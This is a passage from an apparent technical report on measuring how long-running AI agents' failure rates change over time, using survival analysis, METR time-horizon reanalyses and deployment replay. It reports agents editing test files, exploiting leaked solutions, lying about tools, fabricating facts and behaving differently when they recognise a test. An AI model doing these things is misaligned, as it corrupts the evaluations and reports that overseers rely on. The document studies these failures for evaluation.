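The planted fault could be a false note, a withdrawn approval or a missing constraint. Comparing a state containing the fault only with a fresh state would mix the effect of the fault with the effect of a longer history, so Sinha and colleagues included an error-free history of the same length.

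The procedure for the database agent would be as follows:

1. Let several copies of the agent work separately through realistic sequences of tasks, and save the complete state of each copy after 1,000 tasks.
2. Make a damaged version of each saved state by planting one fault.
3. Choose a set of next tasks, including some in which the fault would matter.
4. Run every task from all three states with the same database contents, permissions and tools, and restore the saved state after each run.
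5. For each task, record whether the results differ between the states.

Both agents need the same database because a real database also changes over 1,000 tasks. If the aged agent had a larger database than the fresh one, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent's memory or the extra data caused any difference in behaviour. A second round can change the database while keeping the agent's memory fixed.

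The evaluator should also test several aged copies. In the worked example, a copy has a 61% chance of reaching 1,000 tasks without writing the bad note, so an evaluator with only one aged copy would most likely find no effect, however many next tasks that copy performed. With ten separately aged copies, the chance that none has written the note is only 0.7%. The evaluator should keep a record of copies that made a deletion while ageing, because testing only the others would make ageing look safer than it is.

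In a paired comparison, only tasks whose results differ between the two states give evidence of a difference. Some results will differ by chance, but if the history has no effect, each state should be equally likely to have the better result. Suppose that six tasks end in a deletion when started from the damaged state but not from the aged state, and none do the reverse. If the fault made no difference, the chance of all six deletions coming from the same state would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%.

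At a deletion rate of 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 6,000 pairs to expect six such tasks. Tracking a more common warning sign can reduce the number of pairs needed. For example, the evaluator could record whether the agent checks for a backup before it deletes anything. Suppose the agent skipped the check only when aged in 12 tasks and only when fresh in 2. If ageing had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Such a result would be evidence of a change in behaviour but not an estimate of the new deletion rate, because skipped checks aren't deletions.

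Tests from the damaged state can be used to estimate *d*, the deletion rate once the bad note exists, but *c*, the chance of writing the note, has to be estimated from the ordinary histories. Applying *d* from the first task onward would put the first week's risk at 22% instead of 1.4%. Saving states at several points in a run would provide data on how the hazard changes, and replaying real conversations can supply more realistic histories.

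Finally, the evaluator should let some damaged copies continue working and measure how long the fault lasts. An agent might notice that the supposedly disposable table is receiving new orders and correct its note. If it had a 2% chance of doing so on each task, a bad note would last about one working day on average, and the yearly risk would fall from 99.6% to about 25%. A test that stopped after one task from each state would miss this recovery.

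## Measuring how the failure rate changes during a run

An agent's failure rate rises during a run if the agent repeats its own mistakes, and may fall if it notices and corrects them. Over a long deployment, this change can matter more than the starting rate.

### Extrapolating from the first hour

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in its first hour. Survival analysts often describe a changing hazard with a *Weibull curve*, in which a single number, the shape *k*, sets the direction of change. The hazard falls over time if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. For this agent, the chance of failure within *t* hours is

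R(t) = 1 − 0.99^(tᵏ).

| Length of run | Shape 0.6 (falling) | Shape 1 (constant) | Shape 1.4 (rising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 hours | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 hours | 3.9% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 100 hours | 15% | 63% | 99.8% |

By the hundredth hour, the hazard has fallen to about 0.1% an hour in the first case and risen to 8.5% in the last. The shape of the hazard curve has little effect on the result for a run twice as long as the test, but it almost completely determines the result for a run a hundred times as long.

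The database agent's reset test covered only the first task of a run, so a year of work is 12,500 times as long as any run the developer observed. Given a 0.03% risk of a deletion at the first task, the risk over the year is 8% with a shape of 0.6, 98% with a constant hazard, and almost 100% with a shape of 1.4. With a shape of 1.4, the chance that a deletion has happened passes 50% after about five working days.

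A Weibull hazard cannot fall and then rise, as human mortality does between infancy and old age. The evaluator should therefore look at the hazard at each stage of a run before summarising it with a single shape parameter.

### The half-life debate

Most of the argument about which shape describes AI agents has used data from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. In a separate note, METR (2026) warns that the horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

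Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR obtains it. Software engineers attempted a set of 228 tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. Where it had no valid measurement, for 29% of the tasks, it used an expert's figure. Each AI then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to its success rates:

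S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. GPT-4's 50% horizon is about 4 minutes. METR (2026) derives the horizon for any other success rate from the same curve. For instance, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation, that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close given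 the noise in the data. A constant failure rate would make sense if a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

People did not fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's paper prints 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours.)

Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton suggested that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

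The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's 50% horizon. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on 52-second tasks and 0.1% of the time on ten-hour tasks. With a shape of 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of 3 seconds or less, but it would succeed 6% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven, so the fits did not settle which curve to use. But Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Hamilton estimates that an evaluator would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart at failure rates near 0.01%, which is roughly the database agent's failure rate.

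### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

All of these fits have a more basic problem. Each METR task has only one length, and the data record only whether the agent completed it. The analysts therefore inferred how the hazard changes during a task by comparing short tasks with longer ones, without observing the change directly.

This comparison can mislead because the riskiest tasks tend to fail first, just as a mixed group of companies seems to become safer with time as the riskiest drop out. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks carry a constant 1% chance of failure per minute and half carry a constant 10% chance.

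| Task length | Success, easier half | Success, harder half | Average | Constant hazard, extrapolated from 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| 20 minutes | 82% | 12% | 47% | 39% |
| 40 minutes | 67% | 1.5% | 34% | 15% |
| 80 minutes | 45% | 0.02% | 22% | 2.4% |

A Weibull curve through the first and last averages has a shape of 0.56, which means a steeply falling hazard, even though the hazard doesn't fall in any of the tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Hamilton warned that the data don't separate a task's length from its difficulty.

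Zhao made this point precise with a model in which each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies its hazard throughout, and difficulties have the same distribution at every length. Under this model, a fitted Weibull shape is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. If the fit gives 0.6, the true shape could be 0.6 or any higher value, such as 1 or 2, depending on how difficulty varies between tasks. The same holds for METR's curve, with *β* as the lower limit. Testing more tasks or fitting a better curve would not reveal the true shape, because all of these possibilities produce exactly the same curve.

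Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. They conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard calculated per human minute would appear to drop between 2 and 30 minutes even if the agent's behaviour did not change.

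### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once provides the missing information, because the difficulty stays the same. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task carry as much total risk as one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task. If the hazard rises, the second half of the 60-minute task is riskier than the first, so the two short runs carry as much risk as a single run of less than an hour. With a shape of 2, that single run would last 42 minutes. With a shape of 0.6, which means the hazard falls, it would last 95 minutes.

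In Zhao's notation, if *S*(*t*) is the chance that one run succeeds at length *t*, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

The evaluator plots both curves and compares the task lengths at which they reach the same success rate. If the length for one run is twice the length for two runs, *k* is 1. A ratio below 2 means a rising hazard, and a ratio above 2 means a falling hazard.

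The next table applies this to a METR-style curve with a *β* of 0.8, at the length where a single run succeeds half the time.

| Hazard within each task | Shape | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

If the hazard rises within each task, the overall hazard can show the same gentle decline only if tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Two runs of the same task would then agree more often. In the extreme case, where the agent either always or never solves a given task, both runs would succeed on 50% of tasks.

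This works only if the runs are independent once the task is fixed. Runs launched together may share a server fault, for example, and the extra agreement between their outcomes would look like a rising hazard. The distribution of difficulty also has to be the same at every length. The direction of change doesn't depend on the hazard having a Weibull form, but Zhao's estimator still relies on the success curve having METR's form.

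### Whether longer tasks are harder from the start

Interpreting *k* as a change in the failure rate during a task requires one more assumption, which Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*. The first half hour of a one-hour task must be as hard as the same half hour of work would be if it were the whole task.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks and 60% of 20-step tasks. It may get through the first ten steps of either task 90% of the time, with its hazard rising after that. Or the longer task may be harder throughout, so that the agent has a constant hazard and gets through each half 77% of the time. The final results can't separate these explanations, but a *checkpoint*, a fixed step at which the evaluator records whether the run is still correct, can. At step 10 of the longer task, 90% of runs would still be correct under the first explanation and 77% under the second.

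Zhao proved that this problem affects every estimate based only on final results. As long as each task's success rate falls with length, one survival curve can always be fitted to the results, even if the prefix assumption is false. Final results can contradict the assumption only in unusual cases, such as when the agent does better on longer versions of a task.

To test it directly, Zhao ran four preregistered experiments on a simple arithmetic task. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry from the other. The 24-step version was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length.

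| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, pilot settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
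| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption therefore failed in all four experiments. In the replication with recommended settings, most of the longer task's extra failures in the first 24 steps came near step 24. The failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when these were the last steps and 13.4% when 24 more followed.

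The third experiment separated possible causes of the drop for Qwen3-8B. Lengthening the lists in the prompt, while still asking for only 24 values, accounted for 11.5 points. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 had little clear effect. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, a tiny amount compared with the contexts where researchers usually look for this kind of decline. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also contributed. Some of its runs at length 96 gave no readable answer and counted as failures, but even if all of them had been correct on the shared steps, the drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

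The experiments also contain evidence that does not depend on the prefix assumption. If the hazard doesn't rise during a run, the chance of getting through 48 steps should be at least the square of the chance of getting through 24. In the pilot's 48-step runs, the success rate was on average 49.5 percentage points below that square. So for at least some problems, the average hazard was higher in the second half than in the first. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to the level of a short task.

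These results come from two open models on one artificial task that involves no tools. The author fixed the plans and the analysis code before each experiment but did not register them externally. The experiments are good evidence that the prefix assumption can fail, but they can't show by how much it fails for software tasks.

### METR's data again

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval indicated a falling hazard, but many intervals for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes indicated a rising one.

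| Runs in the analysis | Models with a rising hazard, first release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs launched in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5, the estimated shape was about 3.7 in the first release and 2.2 in the second. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao discusses, independently found shapes above 1 in METR's data after correcting for differences between tasks.

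The reanalysis establishes that METR's success curves give no good reason to assume that the hazard falls during a run, but it doesn't justify assuming that the hazard rises instead. The last row of the table suggests that the result for the second release depends on how METR obtained its human times. The check for correlation between runs was too weak to rule out a serious problem, especially for the first release. And if longer tasks are harder from the start, as in the arithmetic experiments, the method overestimates the shape parameter.

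METR's tasks test whether an agent can complete its work, which is different from whether it works safely. An agent may fail a task by writing a program with a bug that harms nobody, or may delete a customer's table while completing the task. A 50% horizon of ten hours therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of a deletion in ten hours, and a shape parameter of 0.6 or 2 for task success doesn't estimate how the deletion hazard changes during a run. An evaluator can use the methods from this debate but needs new data on the failure in question.

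### Measuring the hazard along a run

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports a larger experiment that did follow agents from step to step. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait until the end for twice as much. The researchers counted taking the early reward as a failure. They ran eight models under 64 combinations of conditions, for a total of 84,540 runs.

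At the first step, 6.2% of agents took the reward. If the same share of the remaining agents had taken it at each later step, 72% would have done so by the end. The published total is 17.6%, which implies that an average of about 0.7% of the remaining agents took it at each later step. (The raw count, 14,025 early claims, gives a total of 16.6%.) Extrapolating from the first step alone would have overestimated the risk of the full run by a factor of four.

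But this pooled decline is ambiguous in the same way as METR's curve. Some agents were told to act as a child or to crave sweets, and these agents tended to leave early. The companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), used only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found a similar spike, with 12.5% of agents claiming at the first step and 24.1% in total. Differences between models therefore can't be the whole explanation, but differences between the assigned personalities remain a possible one.

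Separate curves for each model are more informative than the pooled curve. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, Gemini had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second rise late in the run. Mixing agents with constant hazards can only make the pooled hazard fall or stay level, so the hazard must have increased for some agents late in the run, perhaps because each prompt stated how much time had passed.

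For the database agent, irreversible deletions are too rare to give a useful curve, so the evaluator could again track skipped backup checks instead. In a hypothetical test, the evaluator starts 200 runs of 1,000 tasks each, sets checkpoints every 250 tasks, and records the first skipped check in each run. Server maintenance ends some runs early, at the checkpoints.

| Tasks | Runs without a skipped check at the start | First skipped check | Hazard in this block | Share with no skipped check so far |
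|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 251–500 | 180 | 9 | 5.0% | 90.3% |
| 501–750 | 160 | 12 | 7.5% | 83.5% |
| 751–1,000 | 140 | 14 | 10.0% | 75.1% |

The last column is a *Kaplan–Meier curve*, the standard survival curve for data with censoring. For each block, the evaluator divides the failures by the number of runs still under observation and subtracts the result from one to get the chance of survival, then multiplies these chances together across blocks. The estimated chance of a skipped check within 1,000 tasks is 24.9%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 31%. Dividing the 45 failures by all 200 runs would give 22.5%, which is too low because it treats the interrupted runs as if they had finished safely. Neither figure would be reliable if the maintenance had happened because agents were causing trouble. When a run can end in several ways, the evaluator calculates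 the cumulative incidence of each ending instead.

The hazard seems to double between the first and last blocks, but with so few failures, a difference this large would arise by chance nearly 10% of the time. To use the data more efficiently and allow for known differences between runs, the evaluator can fit a *discrete-time hazard model*, as both reward studies did. It uses one row of data for each run at each step, up to the failure or the end of observation. The model is

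log[h/(1 − h)] = αₜ + βx,

where *h* is the hazard at that step, *αₜ* is a separate level for each step, and *x* marks a condition such as an unusual database layout. The step levels let the hazard rise and fall freely. The condition multiplies the odds of failure by *e*^β. In the eight-model study, acting as a child instead of an adult multiplied them by 8.65. In this basic form, the multiplier is the same at every step, so the evaluator needs an extra term to detect a layout that becomes dangerous only late in a run.

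Known conditions won't capture every difference, so the evaluator should also repeat the same queue of tasks on the same database several times, preferably in separate batches. Suppose the agent reaches task 500 on one database without a skipped check in 90% of runs, and task 1,000 in 70%. A constant hazard would give 81% (0.9 squared) at task 1,000, so the hazard on that database has risen. The evaluator has to make this comparison for each database before averaging, because squaring an overall average would again mix easy and hard databases.

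The last comparison uses the same tasks in runs of two lengths. One group of copies receives a queue of 50 tasks, another receives a queue of 500 that begins with the same 50, and the evaluator compares their results at task 50. The comparison depends on how the longer version is built. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthens tasks either by inserting extra steps or by joining independent tasks. Inserted steps change the early part of the task, whereas joining can leave the first task intact for comparison.

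If the agent can see the whole queue, a longer queue may affect its work from the first task, as the longer lists did for Qwen3-8B. A failure rate measured in 50-task runs would then be too low even for the first day of a longer deployment. If tasks arrive one at a time and the agent doesn't know how many will follow, the short and long versions are identical up to task 50, and the prefix assumption holds by design.

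## Building test runs that resemble the deployment

To measure how the hazard changes, evaluators need runs long enough for it to change. The database agent does 12,500 tasks a year, and a simulated year has to run them in order, so adding machines doesn't make it faster. If a task takes six minutes, 1,000 machines can finish 10,000 reset episodes in an hour, but one simulated year takes 52 days. Evaluators can spend a limited budget in four main ways.

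| Design | What it can show | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many short runs from a reset | The failure rate at the start of a run, and differences between customers | Anything that builds up | Low, because runs go in parallel |
| A few long runs without resets | Build-up, and changes in the hazard | Most differences between customers | High, because each run goes in order |
| Short runs from saved aged states | The failure rate later in a run | How the hazard changes after the saved point | Ageing is slow, but the short runs go in parallel |
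| Replay of real use | The failure rate on requests that people really make | New kinds of use, and the results of the new agent's earlier actions | Low per run, but it needs private records |

### Run length against number of runs

If every task carries the same hazard *p*, it doesn't matter how the evaluator divides the tasks into runs. The probability of a particular record with *k* failures in *N* tasks is pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, which doesn't depend on where one run stops and the next begins. A thousand runs of 10 tasks and 10 runs of 1,000 therefore give the same information about *p*. (If a deletion ends a run early, *N* counts only the tasks that the agent attempted.)

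This stops being true when the hazard changes during a run or differs between customers. The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one deletion in a test of 10,000 tasks, for three of the invented agents from earlier sections. The first has a constant hazard of 0.03%. The second is safe until it writes a bad note in its memory. The third has a 0.3% hazard at the one in ten companies with an unusual database layout, and none elsewhere. Each run uses a different, randomly chosen company's database.

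| Division of 10,000 tasks | Constant hazard | Bad note | Unusual layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs of 1 | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 1,000 runs of 10 | 95% | 2% | 95% |
| 100 runs of 100 | 95% | 21% | 93% |
| 10 runs of 1,000 | 95% | 81% | 63% |
| 1 run of 10,000 | 95% | 99% | 10% |

Long runs are much better at finding the bad note, but they cover too few databases to find the unusual layout reliably. If the evaluator knows there are ten layouts and gives one long run to each, the 63% rises to 95%. Assigning runs this way doesn't help with differences nobody has thought of.

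The tasks in a few long runs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. If a copy writes the bad note at task 100, its next 900 tasks all share that note. Froger and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole sequences, rather than single tasks, when they calculate confidence intervals.

### What resets conceal

In the same experiments, three models scored between 50.4% and 53.8% on programming tasks with resets. Without resets, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within a point of those scores, but DeepSeek v4 Pro lost about 6 points. It also made 542 edits to existing test files, compared with 56 when it did the tasks separately. A developer who compared these models using only tests with resets would not have seen either change.

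A more worrying example comes from a discarded pilot run, in which the test environment mistakenly contained the correct solutions in its hidden version history. Agents working without resets found the solutions during the early tasks and were scoring 100% by the third task. Froger and colleagues never saw the exploit in the reset runs, where each reset erased what the agent had found.

False beliefs can persist in the same way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public experiment in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

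A long test run resembles the deployment only if the same things persist from one task to the next. In the programming sequences above, the conversation and the agent's home directory persisted, but the code was reset to a correct version before each task. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) discusses ChainSWE, a benchmark in which the agent's own code changes can persist too. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. The database agent's mistakes will stay in the database during deployment, so its test runs should not reset the database between tasks.

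Peng and colleagues also propose a way to check whether short runs predict long ones. The evaluator divides a long task into stages, measures the success rate at each stage, multiplies these rates and compares the product with the success rate of complete runs. If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs. If it completes all four in only 10% of runs, the complete runs involve some source of failure that the short tests did not detect.

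The comparison doesn't show what the separate-stage tests missed, because an agent that starts each stage separately may get more time and retries in total, and the starting point may contain hints about the solution. In another benchmark that Peng and colleagues cite, software summarised the context in 71 runs, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. The summaries may have caused the failures, or runs that were already failing may have been more likely to need a summary.

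Resets can make an agent look better or worse. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, resetting the code environment partway through helped on tasks where the uninterrupted agent did badly and hurt on tasks where it did well. Some of this pattern would appear even if resets had no effect, because *LongDS-Bench* grouped tasks by the uninterrupted agent's scores and then compared the reset results with those same scores. Unusually low or high scores tend to move back toward the average on a second attempt.

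### Starting from aged states

An evaluator can test an agent late in a run without repeating the whole run each time by saving its state and restarting from there. Froger and colleagues used this method for training, because running complete sequences of 20 to 50 tasks was too expensive. They let a small model, Muse Glimmer-30B, work until its session exceeded roughly 100,000 tokens, then saved the complete state of the agent and its environment. From each saved state, they ran eight separate continuations of six tasks.

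The model's average reward on the same tasks was 0.537 from a fresh start and 0.232 from the aged states. But in full sessions on two sets of similar benchmark tasks, its success rates were only 3.5 and 1.7 percentage points lower than with resets. The software and scoring differed, so the two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing. The gap may also be because the model had succeeded at only about a quarter of the tasks in the saved histories. If an evaluator ages the database agent in a crude simulation where it fails constantly, the aged copies could look much worse than they would after a month of ordinary work.

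A saved state is also specific to one version of the agent. After an update, the evaluator has to either run new copies long enough to build up their own histories or accept histories that the old version produced. OpenAI has tested the second option on a large scale, using real conversations.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

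1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the replies using fixed definitions of each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
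5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after the release but fixed them before looking at the real rates.

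The main comparison was between Deployment Simulation and *Challenging Prompts*, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers nine of the categories. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, they were correct in 20 and 16 of 27 cases, respectively. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of the forecast rates as a factor of 1.5.

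Assuming that each category's rate will stay the same as the previous model's is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation's estimates were closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but they were no more accurate overall. Four categories illustrate the mixed results.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
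| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, while assuming no change from the previous model would have missed a threefold rise. But for calculator hacking, the forecast was off by a factor of 21, while the previous model's rate was only about 3 times too low. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. An evaluator could report both the forecast and the previous model's rate, and investigate any category where they differ widely.

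### What the replays suggest about path dependence

A replay starts partway through a real conversation, so it is already a kind of aged-state test. The history includes the old model's replies and any mistakes in them, but not the new model's own earlier replies, and the simulation stops after one new reply. If a model's own behaviour strongly affected what it did later, both omissions should cause large errors.

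Williams and colleagues measured the effect of the first omission by giving GPT-5.4 histories from GPT-5.2's conversations and from its own, using the same replay software for both. Using the older model's histories changed the rate by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so it can't explain the largest forecast errors. For the second omission, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, although the paper gives no figures.

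This is evidence against strong path dependence in chat. GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, so its histories probably contained more such lies. If earlier lies had caused most of the later ones, a forecast from GPT-5.2's histories should have been much too low, but it was only 4% too low.

An average over many conversations can hide a strong effect in a few of them. Suppose a model lies in 0.2% of replies after an honest history and in 20% after a history that contains a lie. If 1% of its own histories contain a lie, its overall rate will be about 0.40%. If it is tested on the old model's histories and only 0.3% of those contain a lie, the forecast will be 0.26%. The forecast would be too low by only a factor of 1.5, even though an earlier lie makes the model a hundred times as likely to lie in a reply.

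The result is even weaker evidence about agents. A chat user sees each reply and can object to it, but the database agent's next request may come from someone who never saw its last mistake. A bad chat reply often affects only that conversation, while a bad command changes the database that every later task depends on. The forecasting study also excluded conversations with file attachments and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

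ChainSWE suggests the opposite for agents, whose success rate was 22 percentage points lower when they inherited their own code changes than when they started from correct code. But it measures success at fixing bugs, and it doesn't compare the agents' own code with an older agent's. So we can't tell from either study how strongly the database agent's deletions depend on its history.

Even an error by a factor of 2.5 would matter over a long deployment. If the estimated risk for a year is 10% and the true hazard is 2.5 times the estimated hazard throughout, the real risk is 23%.

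### Simulated tools and recognisable tests

To replay an agent's work, the evaluator needs tools that respond to the agent's commands. Connecting an untested agent to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, and rebuilding those systems as they were on a past day is often impractical. Williams and colleagues instead had another model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

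The simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. In a test of the simulator's realism, GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

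This shows that typical sessions look realistic, but it doesn't show the same for unusual events such as irreversible deletions. The original session is least useful when the new agent does something the old one didn't. For example, if no earlier agent deleted the billing table, the records don't show what happens when one does. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by running real database software on a disposable copy of the data and simulating only outside services, such as email.

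The simulator can also reproduce outages from the original session, which is useful because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. Benchmarks tend to remove such failures. In the experiments without resets, for example, Froger and colleagues reran any task that an infrastructure failure had interrupted. The database agent's test should include some interruptions.

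OpenAI has since used simulation to compare newer agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Astra's system card. Such a comparison can help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't give the rate of misbehaviour to expect in a customer's deployment.

Evaluators without private records can replay public conversations, but their forecasts will be less accurate. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI found that the forecasts were worst where use had changed most since the WildChat conversations were collected, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour. A year of the company's own database requests would therefore be a better source of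 tasks than any public collection.

Real histories also make a test harder to recognise. When asked to identify transcripts that came from tests, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that when agents faced warnings, restrictions or obstacles, all six models in the study behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A measured failure rate can therefore be too high or too low when an agent recognizes a test, depending on what it thinks the evaluator wants.

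A long simulation gives an agent more chances to become suspicious. In Vending-Bench, for example, one agent believed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. If each task has a 0.1% chance of revealing the simulation, the agent has a 63% chance of noticing within 1,000 tasks, and it may then record its suspicion in its notes. The evaluator should search the agent's reasoning and notes for the first sign of suspicion and compare its behaviour before and after that point.

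### Staged release as a further test

The most realistic test is a small part of the deployment itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving from research in isolated environments to closely monitored internal use and then to outside users. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a limited preview and continued testing during it before a broader release. For the database agent, a staged release would be a long run without resets, with real requests and real staff. It could show, for instance, whether people stop reading the agent's requests for approval after a month without problems.

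Using an early stage of deployment as a test can also cause real harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before its release. An early stage therefore needs its own testing and safeguards.

Suppose five companies each try the database agent for 50 working days, or 2,500 tasks. With a constant hazard of 0.03% per task, there is a 98% chance that at least one company permanently loses data. The trial should therefore make deletions reversible, for example with a delay like Railway's and backups that the agent can't reach. The evaluator would still count every deletion that would have been permanent without these protections.

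The trial is most useful if the other customers wait for its results. The agent with the bad note has a 51% chance of making a deletion within 50 days at any one company, so the chance of seeing at least one across five companies is 97%. If every customer started on the same day, all the copies would be equally old, and no customer could learn from problems in an older copy. The remaining weakness is that staff may watch a new agent more closely during a trial than they will later.

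### A design for the database agent

The developer already has the 10,000 reset episodes, so the budget should go to longer runs. The tasks should come from the company's own past requests, and the agent should receive them one at a time in their original order.

| Part of the test | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
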